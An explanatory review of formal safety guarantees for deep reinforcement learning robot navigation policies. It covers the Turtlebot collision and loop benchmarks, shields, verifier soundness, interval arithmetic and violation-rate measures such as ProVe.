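# Formal safety guarantees for deep reinforcement learning in robot navigation: the benchmarks and what they test

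## What a safety guarantee for a learned navigation policy says

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control a machine by trial and error. In robot navigation, the trained network, called the policy, takes in the robot's sensor readings at each time step and returns a movement command. A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a precisely described event never happens, such as the robot driving forward when an obstacle is within its stopping distance. Every such proof applies to a model that covers the network, usually the sensors, and sometimes the robot's motion. Researchers compare proof methods on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with a stated property to check. Because the benchmarks model very different things, "safe" can have quite different meanings from one result to another.

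### Training the policy

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses policies trained for the Turtlebot 3, a fairly inexpensive wheeled robot that many research groups use. The task is mapless navigation, in which the robot has to reach a target using only the target's relative position and readings from its lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along a laser beam. The network's input at each step, called the observation, consists of nine numbers: seven lidar distances and the angle and distance to the target.

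The network passes these numbers through two layers of 16 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A final weighted sum gives three outputs, one each for moving forward, turning left and turning right, and the robot executes the action with the highest output. The policy has 483 adjustable numbers, very few by the standards of deep learning.

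Training sets those numbers. The simulated robot acts, and after each step the training program computes a reward,

R_t = (d_{t−1} − d_t) · α − β,

where d_t is the distance to the target at step t, α = 3 scales the progress made, and β = 0.001 is a small charge for every step. Arrival adds 1 and a collision subtracts 1. The learning algorithm (Amir and colleagues tried three: DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) then shifts the weights so as to raise the expected sum of rewards. A collision in this scheme has a price, but nothing forbids it. If some layout of obstacles comes up once in ten thousand runs, a policy that crashes there loses almost nothing on average, and training puts almost no pressure on it to change.

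### Success rates and proofs

Amir and colleagues kept the 780 policies that had a success rate of at least 96% during training. They then checked whether each policy would move the robot forward at any possible sensor reading where an obstacle is close, either ahead or slightly to one side, and the robot still has room to turn away. Such a reading existed for 752 policies, including all 260 trained with DDQN. When they added three checks for endless turning on the spot, two policies passed all the checks.

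Trials miss these readings because they sample only the situations that a robot happens to meet. A record without collisions doesn't prove a robot safe, since a robot that collides in 1% of its runs still has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 independent runs without a collision. This calculation also assumes that future rooms resemble the test rooms.

The comparison is a little unfair to trials, though, because a counterexample proves that the policy fails on some reading but not how often a robot would encounter that reading. Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map can encounter any arrangement of obstacles, and they reproduced violations on a physical Turtlebot, so the counterexamples are hard to dismiss as artefacts. Still, 752 is the number of policies with at least one flaw, not an estimate of crashes.

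Amir and colleagues also ran gradient attacks, which search for failures by changing an input step by step towards a violation. These found 1,421 collision violations where the verifier found 2,126. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, class such searches as falsification: they are good at finding bugs, but finding none does not guarantee that the policy is safe.

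### The five parts of a benchmark

A benchmark in this area has a robot model, a sensor model, a policy, a safety property, and a verdict or score.

The robot model specifies how the robot moves after each action. The Turtlebot in the study above turns in place in 30-degree steps and changes position only when it moves forward, so only forward moves can cause a collision. The sensor model specifies what readings the policy receives and how large their errors may be. The Turtlebot's seven lidar beams are 30 degrees apart and reach one metre, which leaves about 52 centimetres between the ends of neighbouring beams. A chair leg easily fits in that gap, and a proof about lidar readings does not cover a chair leg that no beam hits.

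The policy is one particular trained network, often kept small enough for the verification tool to handle. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) limited their hidden layers to 26 units for this reason in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. The safety property states what must never happen, in terms of quantities that the other parts of the guarantee supply, such as a distance, a position or an output of the network.

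The verdict may be a proof or a counterexample, and a score may be a collision rate or some other number. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets none for a timeout. These points measure the verifier's performance, not the policy's safety, so a verifier can earn full marks by correctly reporting that a policy is unsafe.

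He and colleagues grade policies on average cost and safety rate. Average cost is the number of steps per run that the robot spends within half a metre of an obstacle. For the safety rate, they compute guaranteed bounds on the movement command at each state along a run when every input may be off by up to 0.01. They then try nine commands from within those bounds in a motion model for one control interval, and rate the state safe if none leads to a collision. RCPO, an existing method that subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, had the lower average cost (1.17 against 1.52 for their own method), but their method had the higher safety rate (99.1% against 97.4%). They conclude that average cost alone is a poor indicator of safety. They may well be right, but this result is weak evidence because the difference in average cost is much smaller than the spread around either figure,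 which is roughly 1.5.

### Open-loop, closed-loop and shielded guarantees

An open-loop guarantee concerns the network alone. Write f for the policy, X for a set of observations and Y for the set of unsafe outputs. The guarantee is then

for every x in X: f(x) ∉ Y.

In the Turtlebot study, X is the set of observations in which the beam towards the obstacle reads less than the collision distance, the other beams show room to turn, and the target is still some way off. Y is the set of outputs in which "forward" scores highest. The formula doesn't include the robot's motion, which is only used earlier, to calculate the collision distance from the robot's shape and step length. If that distance is wrong, the robot can be unsafe even though the proof is valid.

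The probabilistic version puts a distribution on X and bounds the chance of an unsafe output: P[f(x) ∈ Y] ≤ δ. If the distribution is uniform, this probability is the violation rate, the share of X by volume on which the policy is unsafe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) separates methods whose bounds on this probability hold with certainty from "probably sound" methods, whose bounds hold only with a preset confidence. A guarantee may therefore be called "probabilistic" because it bounds a probability, because it holds only with some confidence, or both.

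A closed-loop guarantee brings in the motion. The action moves the robot, the move changes the sensor readings, and the new readings go back into the policy. With g for the robot model and o for the sensor model, the state s of the robot and its surroundings evolves as

s_{t+1} = g(s_t, f(o(s_t))),

and the guarantee is

for every s_0 in X_0 and every t ≥ 0: s_t ∉ S_unsafe,

where X_0 is the set of starting states and S_unsafe the set of collision states. A weaker version stops at a time limit T. Manganaris and colleagues use a more general form, in which every path from the starting set must satisfy some specification; "never enter S_unsafe" is one such specification, and "eventually reach the target" is another. The probabilistic version bounds the chance that a path enters S_unsafe at all: P[s_t ∈ S_unsafe for some t ≤ T] ≤ λ.

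In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out that a policy can be robust at every time step and still fail over a long run because small errors compound. In He and colleagues' simulated runs that ended in a collision, their check still rated 94.4% of the states safe. When they moved the policy to a physical Jackal robot, collisions rose from 1.7% of runs to 8.0%, with wide error bars on both, but the overall safety rate hardly changed (99.1% and 99.2%). This can happen because most states on the way to a crash are harmless for the next control interval. He and colleagues state that only the bounds on the commands carry a formal guarantee and that the collision check proves nothing about the closed loop.

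A shielded guarantee shifts the burden away from the network. A shield is a component that checks each action before the robot executes it and blocks or replaces those that fail. If A(s) is the set of actions that pass the check in state s, and a_t is the action that the robot actually executes, the guarantee is

for every t: a_t ∈ A(s_t).

The guarantee does not depend on how good the network is. For the whole path to be safe, every action in A(s) must lead only to safe states, and each of those states must have at least one action that passes. The same argument then applies at each later step. The guarantee holds "within the assumed model", in the words of *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities.) Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) note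 in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a shield can work during training as well as afterwards.

The probabilistic version of the shield is trickier than it looks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) gives each action a value, the lowest probability of a later violation that is still achievable after taking it. The obvious rule would then be a fixed threshold λ, which allows only actions with

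val(s, a) ≤ λ.

The paper mentions this rule but builds a different one, the δ-shield, which blocks any action whose value is too much worse than that of the best available action. A fixed threshold would leave the robot with no permitted action wherever every action is riskier than λ.

The threshold also does not cap the risk of a whole run. Suppose λ is 0.1, and a shortcut along a ledge carries a 5% risk of a fall but otherwise returns the robot to safe ground. A threshold shield allows the shortcut every time, because the robot could avoid the ledge for good after each success. A policy that takes it twenty times falls with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* stresses that standard probabilistic shields do not, in general, guarantee that the overall chance of reaching a bad state stays below a chosen limit. It also presents shields that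 do, and proves that none of them can be maximally permissive, so the guarantee requires some loss of freedom for the policy.

### What a verifier returns

A verifier checks the open-loop property by searching for a counterexample, an x in X with f(x) in Y. The verdict SAT (satisfiable) means that such an x exists, and the verifier returns it. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds. VNN-COMP follows the same convention. A verifier may also return "unknown" or run out of time. In the Turtlebot study, 9.6% of all queries hit a 12-hour limit, and all of these were about loops of twelve consecutive turns.

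A verifier is sound if it never declares a system safe when its model of that system is unsafe, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Even a verifier whose method is sound can have bugs in its code. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples and found that three leading verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT) had declared false properties proved. The 780-policy study also used Marabou. The SAT verdicts in that study are fairly safe from such bugs, since anyone can run the network on the counterexample and check the output, but there is no such quick check for an UNSAT verdict. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic but unsound for the deployed version, which uses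 rounded arithmetic.

Complete verification can take a lot of computation. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so the 32 units of the Turtlebot policy allow up to 2³², more than four billion, combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard. Many verifiers therefore over-approximate by computing a set R(X) that contains every output the network can produce on X, and probably some that it cannot. If R(X) does not meet Y, the property holds. If R(X) lies inside Y, every observation in X leads to an unsafe action. A partial overlap is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that such methods in general can produce proofs, but leave the question open when they fail.

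A toy policy shows this in numbers. It has two inputs, the free distance ahead x₁ and the free distance to the side x₂, both in metres, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.8

The robot moves forward if y ≥ 0 and turns otherwise. The property to prove is that the robot never moves forward when x₁ is between 0.1 and 0.2 and x₂ is between 0.5 and 1.0, so Y is the set y ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic takes the lowest and highest value of each unit and combines them. For instance, it calculates the highest y as the highest h₁ minus the lowest h₂ minus 0.8.

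| Range of x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | −1.1 to 0.1 | overlaps Y, no verdict |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.3 to 0.65 | −0.85 to −0.15 | misses Y, proved |
| 0.75 to 1.0 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 0.55 to 0.9 | −0.85 to −0.15 | misses Y, proved |

The first row fails because its upper bound combines h₁ at x₂ = 1.0 with h₂ at x₂ = 0.5, and x₂ cannot have both values at once. Cutting the range in half shrinks that error enough to prove the property on each half, and so on the whole range. This case is also small enough to check by hand. Both units are on throughout X, so y = 2x₁ − 0.8, which runs from −0.6 to −0.4. The policy starts to move forward when the obstacle is 0.4 metres away. If the property instead covered every obstacle within half a metre, the verdict would be SAT, with x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.6 as a counterexample (y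 = 0.1).

Verifiers automate this cutting with a method called branch and bound. Boetius and colleagues describe how it turns incomplete interval arithmetic into a complete method, though the number of pieces can grow exponentially. In the literature, "no verdict" is easily confused with "safe". For methods that compute output sets, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as R(X) lying wholly inside Y. The first row of the table is not a violation by that definition, but it does not prove safety either.

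### Step-wise, multi-step and enumeration methods

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues sort methods into three groups by the question each is used to answer. Step-wise methods check single decisions and give open-loop guarantees. Multi-step methods analyze whole paths, and this group also includes shields and certificates from control theory that keep a system inside a safe region. Enumeration methods return the set of all observations in X that lead to an unsafe action, whereas a step-wise method stops after finding one. Methods in any of the three groups can be exact or probabilistic.

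The survey rates step-wise tools as the most mature, and its speed comparison of verifiers is entirely open-loop. The comparison uses aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), an aircraft formation task called Dubin's rejoin, and two standard control exercises, CartPole and LunarLander. It doesn't include a ground robot with lidar, although that is the survey's running example.

For multi-step verification, they report a lack of standardized benchmarks, which they attribute to "fundamental difficulties in modeling dynamics, uncertainty, and temporal specifications". Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because the ARCH-COMP competition has a category for neural network controllers that specifies safety over the states of a modelled physical system. Farrell and colleagues point to it as the counterpart to VNN-COMP, which covers isolated networks. The finding makes more sense as a remark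 about the lack of agreement on benchmarks. A closed-loop problem requires a choice of equations of motion, a range of disturbances and a time horizon, and no common choice of these yet exists for learned policies.

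## Lidar navigation tasks: checking one decision at a time

Before a verifier can check a single decision, someone has to translate a requirement such as "avoid collisions" into numerical bounds, and much of the proof's value depends on that translation. The 2022 Turtlebot study by Amir and colleagues is a useful example because they published every bound they used. They also adapted the task to suit the verifier. An earlier network for the same robot had 64 units per layer and five actions. They cut this to 16 units and three actions, and report similar performance with faster verification. The robot's lidar covers a full circle out to 3.5 metres, but the policy receives only seven beams across the front half, capped at one metre.

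### From a collision to bounds on inputs and outputs

The inputs x₀ to x₆ are the lidar distances from left to right, so x₃ is the distance straight ahead. The angle to the target is x₇ and the distance to it is x₈. The outputs y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. Every input runs from 0 to 1, and since the beams reach one metre, each lidar input equals the distance in metres.

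The bounds come from three lengths. The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so no obstacle can be closer to it than 0.135 metres. One forward step covers 0.05 metres, so the robot needs at least 0.185 metres in front of it to take a step. At 0.2 metres it has room for any of the three actions. The forward-collision query asks the verifier for an input with

0.135 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.185,
0.2 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for the other six beams,
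0 ≤ x₇ ≤ 1 and 0.2 ≤ x₈ ≤ 1,

for which the network returns

y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂.

The first line puts an obstacle just ahead, the second leaves the robot room to turn away, and the third allows any target except one the robot has nearly reached. The left-collision and right-collision queries instead put the short reading on x₂ or x₄, the beams 30 degrees to either side.

Amir and colleagues state that a violation leads to a collision in at most two steps. If an obstacle is straight ahead at 0.185 metres, the far end of the interval, one step brings the robot into contact with it. If the robot is roughly a disc of radius 0.135 metres, an obstacle at the same distance on a side beam at 30 degrees is still 0.144 metres away after one step, and the robot hits it only by moving forward again.

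### Loops and the sliding window

A policy that only turned on the spot would pass all three collision queries, so Amir and colleagues also wanted to check for progress. Because "the robot eventually reaches the target" is hard to express without a map, they used a weaker requirement, that the robot does not turn on the spot forever.

The alternating-loop query tests whether the policy can turn right and then immediately left. Because these two turns return the robot to its first reading and the policy is deterministic, the robot will repeat them forever. The left-cycle and right-cycle queries test for twelve turns in the same direction, which make a full circle. In all these queries, every beam reads at least 0.2 metres, so the robot has a way out.

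To answer such a query the verifier has to run the network two or twelve times, and each reading must fit with the one before it. An obstacle can't vanish between two steps. Normally one would need a map to enforce this, but here the beams are 30 degrees apart and the robot also turns by 30 degrees. After a right turn, all but one of the beams point where a neighbouring beam pointed before. If the readings were (l₁, l₂, …, l₇), they become

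(l₂, l₃, …, l₇, l₈),

and only l₈ is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and its angle shifts by one twelfth of a full turn. Amir and colleagues call this device a sliding window.

Each loop query amounts to a small closed-loop proof, which is possible because turning on the spot leaves every distance unchanged. A forward step changes each reading by an amount that depends on the shape of the obstacles, so the sliding window cannot link one forward step to the next. None of the three loop queries would therefore detect a robot that keeps circling a table. Even short loops are slow to check, since twelve copies of the network contain 384 ReLU units instead of 32. The collision queries usually took seconds, the two-step queries minutes and the twelve-step queries a few hours.

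### What the verifier found

Amir and colleagues trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the value of each action, Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, and PPO also adjusts the policy but limits how much each update can change it. The table shows how many policies violated each property. The numbers in brackets are how many queries ended without an answer.

| Property violated | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
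|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Left collision | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Right collision | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Any of the three collisions | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Left cycle | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Right cycle | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Only 28 of the 780 policies passed the three collision checks, 24 of them trained with PPO. Of these 28, 26 failed the loop checks, so 778 policies violated at least one of the six properties. The two that passed every check were both trained with PPO. However, PPO policies fell into the alternating loop more often than Reinforce policies.

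The comparison on full circles is uncertain because many queries timed out. Amir and colleagues report that DDQN policies entered a cycle in 44.8% of cases, Reinforce policies in 30.7% and PPO policies in 12.4%, but these percentages count only the queries that finished. All the timeouts occurred on these twelve-step queries, and more than half of the DDQN ones have no answer. Depending on how the unfinished queries would have turned out, the true figure is between 22% and 73% for DDQN, 24% and 46% for Reinforce, and 11% and 24% for PPO. PPO probably does best, but the ranges for DDQN and Reinforce overlap too much to rank them.

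Training for longer did not reliably remove a flaw. Each random starting point produced a family of five policies that differed only in how long they had trained. Amir and colleagues counted how often a family satisfied a cycle property and then violated it after further training. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO.

The two surviving policies differed greatly in usefulness. To compare them, Amir and colleagues measured what they call bravery. They used the verifier to check whether a policy would ever move forward with an obstacle ahead closer than some distance d and the other beams clear. If not, they raised d, and otherwise they lowered it. About seven such checks narrow the range from 0.18 to 1 metre down to a centimetre, and the bravery score is the inverse of that distance. One policy would move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42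 metres away, while the other never did so below 0.88 metres, near the limit of its beams' range. A policy that cautious may fail to reach a target next to an obstacle. However, the score depends only on the lidar reading for which the policy moves forward with an obstacle nearest, so a policy with a high score may still be timid most of the time.

According to an appendix, a violation counted only if the unsafe action's score beat the others by a set margin: 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. For the loop queries, the margin was divided by the number of steps. Amir and colleagues chose these values so that each exceeded 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best action in about 4,000 sampled decisions. However, the robot executes the highest-scoring action even if its lead is small. A policy that passed could therefore still drive into an obstacle, and the unsafe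 action's lead could be as large as the leads in three quarters of the policy's ordinary decisions.

The margin is meant for comparing algorithms whose outputs have very different scales. It seems reasonable for ranking them, although the ranking then depends partly on the choice of margin. It is poorly suited to a safety proof. The count of 752 policies with a collision violation may be too low, and the two policies that passed have a weaker guarantee than "UNSAT" suggests.

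Reinforce and PPO train policies that pick actions at random with learned probabilities, but Amir and colleagues treated these policies as deterministic. If a robot does pick actions at random, a counterexample shows that the bad action can happen but not how likely it is.

They used the same margins when they compared the verifier with a gradient attack. The attack found 405 of the 765 collision violations among DDQN policies, 671 of 761 for Reinforce and 345 of 600 for PPO, or about two thirds overall. The attack was fairly modest, since each search began at the centre of the input box and took 40 steps of 0.01. It could shift any input by at most 0.4, so it never reached the outermost target angles. With more starting points, it would probably have found more violations.

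### What the physical trials checked

Amir and colleagues then ran policies on a real Turtlebot 3. They report that policies the verifier had flagged did collide or get stuck in loops, and they published a video of some cases. This is evidence that the counterexamples also occur with real motors and a real lidar.

The trials checked only the failures that the verifier had found. Neither the main text nor the appendices report the number of trials, the number of policies tested, the collision rate, or any figures on how the two policies that passed verification performed in a real room. Testing those two would have been more useful to anyone who wants to rely on a proof. If one of them had hit something, the cause would have to lie in the bounds, the margin, the sensors or the motion, and each would need a different fix.

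### What the collision properties leave out

The queries let each beam vary independently of its neighbours, so they cover many readings that would be unusual in a building, such as one beam at 0.2 metres, the next at a full metre and the one after that at 0.2 again. A corridor will not produce this pattern, but seven well-placed posts could, so Amir and colleagues are right that a robot without a map might in principle meet it. Some of the 752 flawed policies may fail only on readings like these, and the study does not separate them from policies that fail in front of ordinary obstacles such as a cupboard.

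The queries also miss some ordinary situations, which is more worrying. In each of the three collision queries, exactly one beam is short and the other six must read at least 0.2 metres. But a flat wall close to the robot shortens several beams at once. If the wall is straight ahead at distance d, the beams on either side of the centre read d / cos 30°, which reaches 0.2 only if d is at least 0.173 metres. The forward-collision query therefore covers a flat wall straight ahead only when it is between 17.3 and 18.5 centimetres away. A robot 20 centimetres from the wall can step forward to 15 centimetres without violating any of the queries. Now three beams are short, none of the three queries applies, and the next step forward is a collision. A policy that behaves well on the covered readings will quite likely stop here too, but nobody has proved that it will.

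A thin obstacle can also fall between two beams, even at close range. Neighbouring beams are 2 × 0.5 × sin 15°, or about 26 centimetres, apart at a distance of half a metre, and still almost 10 centimetres apart at the collision distance of 18.5 centimetres. At that distance, a table leg five centimetres thick, midway between the central beam and the next one, is less than five centimetres off the robot's centre line, while the robot extends about seven centimetres or more to each side. All seven beams may then register free space, and the policy can drive the robot into the leg without violating any property. The lidar measures in all directions and could supply more beams, but using only seven keeps the network small, and the sliding window depends on the 30-degree spacing.

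The thresholds also depend on accurate readings. If the lidar measures 19 centimetres when the true distance is 18, the reading falls outside the query although the danger is the same. Widening the interval would fix this but would also forbid some harmless steps.

The properties also don't include speeds. A person walking towards the robot produces the same single reading as a person standing still, so a proof about that reading doesn't distinguish between them. The loop properties further assume that nothing in the room changes for up to twelve turns. A moving obstacle might help here by changing the reading and breaking the loop. Amir and colleagues list moving objects and policies with memory as future work.

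### A larger robot and a boat

Researchers at the University of Verona, some of whom also worked on the Turtlebot study, had already tried single-decision checks on other robots. In *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2021) used a simulated Robotnik Kairos, a mobile robot that can also drive sideways. Its policy receives 51 laser distances from all around the robot and chooses among six actions. They tested whether a robot learns to navigate more safely if it starts in easy rooms. They compared three groups of policies, all trained for the same total of six million steps. One group trained only in the hardest room. The other two worked through three rooms of increasing difficulty, and in one of these groups the researchers froze part of the network after each room to preserve what it had learned.

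The five properties describe sensible decisions. One requires the robot to go straight or turn right when an obstacle is close on the left, wherever the target is. "Close" means a reading below a quarter of the input range. In the formal version, ten neighbouring beams are short at once, which describes a wide surface such as a wall. The Turtlebot queries mostly miss this case. The remaining 41 beams can take any value, so the property would still allow the robot to go straight even if they showed an obstacle ahead. A separate property covers obstacles on the left and in front together, so the five have to be read as a set.

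The violation rate, averaged over the properties, was 6.86% with the frozen layers, 9.42% for the curriculum without freezing and 10.44% for training only in the hardest room. In simulated test rooms, the policies with frozen layers had about 10% fewer collisions than those trained only in the hardest room. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues conclude that the formal analysis confirms the tests, which is true for the best method but not for the other two. The curriculum without freezing had a lower violation rate than the hardest-room training but slightly more collisions (0.8%), a small difference that may be noise. The team left moving obstacles and physical robots to later work.

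On water, even perfect decisions may not keep a vehicle safe. In *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021) simulated a small drone boat with two propellers, a top speed of three metres per second and 15 lidar beams across the front. Waves make the task non-stationary, so the same action after the same reading can have different results at different times. The researchers checked three properties, for obstacles on the left, on the right and on both sides. They based the thresholds for "near" on the distance the boat needs to turn away from a fixed obstacle at top speed. This calculation does not account for waves pushing the boat sideways. They say they cannot formally guarantee the boat's safety in every situation, and aim for rational decisions instead.

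They looked at the most successful policies from several training runs and found that success was a poor indicator of safety. With one learning algorithm, the violation rate for an obstacle on the left averaged 9.3% in one run and 0.0% in another. They also found that searching a stored list of the unsafe regions took less than 0.09 seconds. The boat makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so it could check each reading against the list before acting and avoid the unsafe decisions, much as a shield would.

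The boat's policy also complicates the proof because one of its layers is an LSTM, which has a memory, so the policy's output depends on earlier readings as well as the current one. The three properties bound only the 17 current inputs. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues argue that a proof for such a policy must cover every memory state that a real history could produce. They add that most existing methods ignore the memory or follow it for a fixed number of steps, and that the usual over-approximations may include memory states that no history can produce. Verifiers may then report failures that could never happen.

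In *Aquatic Navigation*, a second aquatic benchmark, Corsi, Farinelli and Camponogara (2024) simulated an underwater vehicle with 28 distance sensors that has to find its way through a cave. To show the effect of currents, they steered one vehicle by hand through still water and then replayed the same actions on a second vehicle in a current. The second vehicle hit the walls three times. A trained policy would do better than a replay because it reacts to new readings, but the example shows that a list of correct decisions is little help in predicting the vehicle's path when something else is also moving it.

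Corsi and colleagues then tested trained policies in a digital model of Porth yr Ogof, a real cave in South Wales, using scans for the cave's shape and simulated water. A penalty for being close to the walls reduced collisions but did not eliminate them. The later benchmark has more realistic motion than the earlier one, but its guarantee is weaker because Corsi and colleagues proved no properties. They list formal verification and tests on physical vehicles as future work.

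### Newer work on the same tasks

Verifier developers have since reused the Turtlebot queries to test their tools. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses 90 queries for which the verifier Marabou had found no violation. For each one, Marabou produces a proof that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that every method it tested solved all 2,340 collision queries and produced proofs within the time and memory limits. *Cubing for Tuning* (2025) uses 259 of the alternating-loop queries to look for faster settings for Marabou.

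So computation is no longer much of an obstacle for networks of this size, at least when checking single decisions. The 2025 set contains the same 2,126 violations and 214 passes as the original, which suggests that the bounds and margins haven't changed either. A checked proof makes it less likely that a software bug produced a false pass, but it doesn't address the problem of the table leg.

Other researchers choose the inputs to check differently. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) argue that hand-written properties are impractical for difficult problems because they are hard-coded and require knowledge of the task. Their method, CROP, collects properties from unsafe interactions during training and merges those that describe similar situations. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use sampling to estimate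 how much a policy violates its properties, then use the estimate to improve the policy. They report fewer unsafe states on standard benchmarks and in real-world navigation. Properties collected during training should be closer to the situations a robot actually meets, but they don't cover dangers that never come up in training, which a person writing bounds by hand might have thought of.

He and colleagues (2026) simulated a TurtleBot3 with 20 lidar inputs in a ten-by-ten-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. They checked small sensor errors around the states the robot had visited, rather than written regions. This avoids the implausible readings in the 2022 queries, but it gives no information about places where the robot has not been. The check is also slow, at about 2.5 seconds per state or almost four minutes per run, so it serves to inspect a run afterwards.

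Their physical test is much better documented than the one from 2022. It consisted of 500 trials with a Jackal robot in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout. In the trials that ended in a collision, 91.0% of the states still passed the check, compared with 99.9% in successful trials, so the check does give some indication of danger.

Verification results can also be used while the robot drives. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) search for the regions where a policy acts unsafely and use them to build a control layer that corrects its actions. They tested this layer on a mobile robot task and an aquatic one, in simulation and on a real robot.

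Some faults appear only across many decisions, such as a robot repeatedly swerving from side to side when no single move is dangerous. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) addresses these with rules about behaviour over time, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "within the next two seconds, the speed drops below this value". Each recorded run gets a score for each rule. The score is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks the rule, and its size shows by how much. The designer then adjusts the reward and trains the policy again. Retraining in this way raised compliance with a rule about smooth driving by 27% on a physical TurtleBot3. The method needs no access to the neural network, which suits a regulator who cannot inspect a manufacturer's software. But it evaluates only recorded runs, and Sakano and colleagues leave open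 how to choose runs that reveal rare failures.

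## How much of the input space is unsafe: rates, regions and competition problem sets

Amir and colleagues found that 778 of their 780 Turtlebot policies failed at least one check, so the verdicts barely distinguished one policy from another. A policy that drives into every wall gets the same verdict as one that goes wrong on a single unusual sensor reading.

In 2021 Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the violation rate as a finer measure. With X_unsafe for the unsafe part of the property's input set X, it is

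v = volume(X_unsafe) / volume(X).

They had in mind broad rules such as "if there is an obstacle close on the right, never turn right". Such a rule covers so many readings that a trained network rarely obeys it everywhere, so a plain verifier would report a violation for almost every policy. (In their paper, SAT means that the property holds, which is the reverse of the convention in VNN-COMP.)

The toy policy from the first section moves forward once the free distance ahead, x₁, reaches 0.4 metres. Suppose the property forbids moving forward when x₁ is between 0.1 and 0.5 metres and the free distance to the side, x₂, is between 0.5 and 1.0 metres. The policy violates the property for x₁ from 0.4 to 0.5, a quarter of the range, so its violation rate v is 25%. A policy that moved forward only from 0.49 metres would also fail verification, but its violation rate would be 2.5%.

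### How ProVe computes the rate

Corsi and colleagues' tool, ProVe, starts with the whole input box and uses interval arithmetic to bound the score of every action over it. If the unsafe action's highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other action, the policy never picks the unsafe action in that box, and ProVe sets the box aside as safe. If the unsafe action's lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, the policy always picks it, and the whole box counts towards the violation rate. If the ranges overlap, ProVe splits the box in two along one input and repeats the procedure on each half.

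For the toy policy, cutting the input set into equal boxes gives these results:

| Number of boxes | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 64 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 256 | 68.75% | 18.75% | 12.5% |

The true split is 75% safe and 25% unsafe. The undecided boxes form a strip around x₁ = 0.4, where the policy switches actions, and each round of cuts halves the strip's width. ProVe cuts only undecided boxes, so it would need 64 new boxes for the last row instead of 256. This takes little computation with two inputs, but the Turtlebot policy in the ProVe study has twelve, and halving a single box along each one produces 4,096 boxes.

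To ensure the cutting ends, ProVe doesn't distinguish between readings less than a step ε apart. Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of the lidar, which is sensible for a robot, although the result then covers only readings at that resolution.

The boxes don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can process many at once. On 15 standard properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and an older verifier, Neurify, took 25,527. Most of that 22-fold speedup comes from one property that took Neurify more than five hours. Without that property, the speedup is about 7.5-fold. ProVe was slower than Neurify on four of the easier properties.

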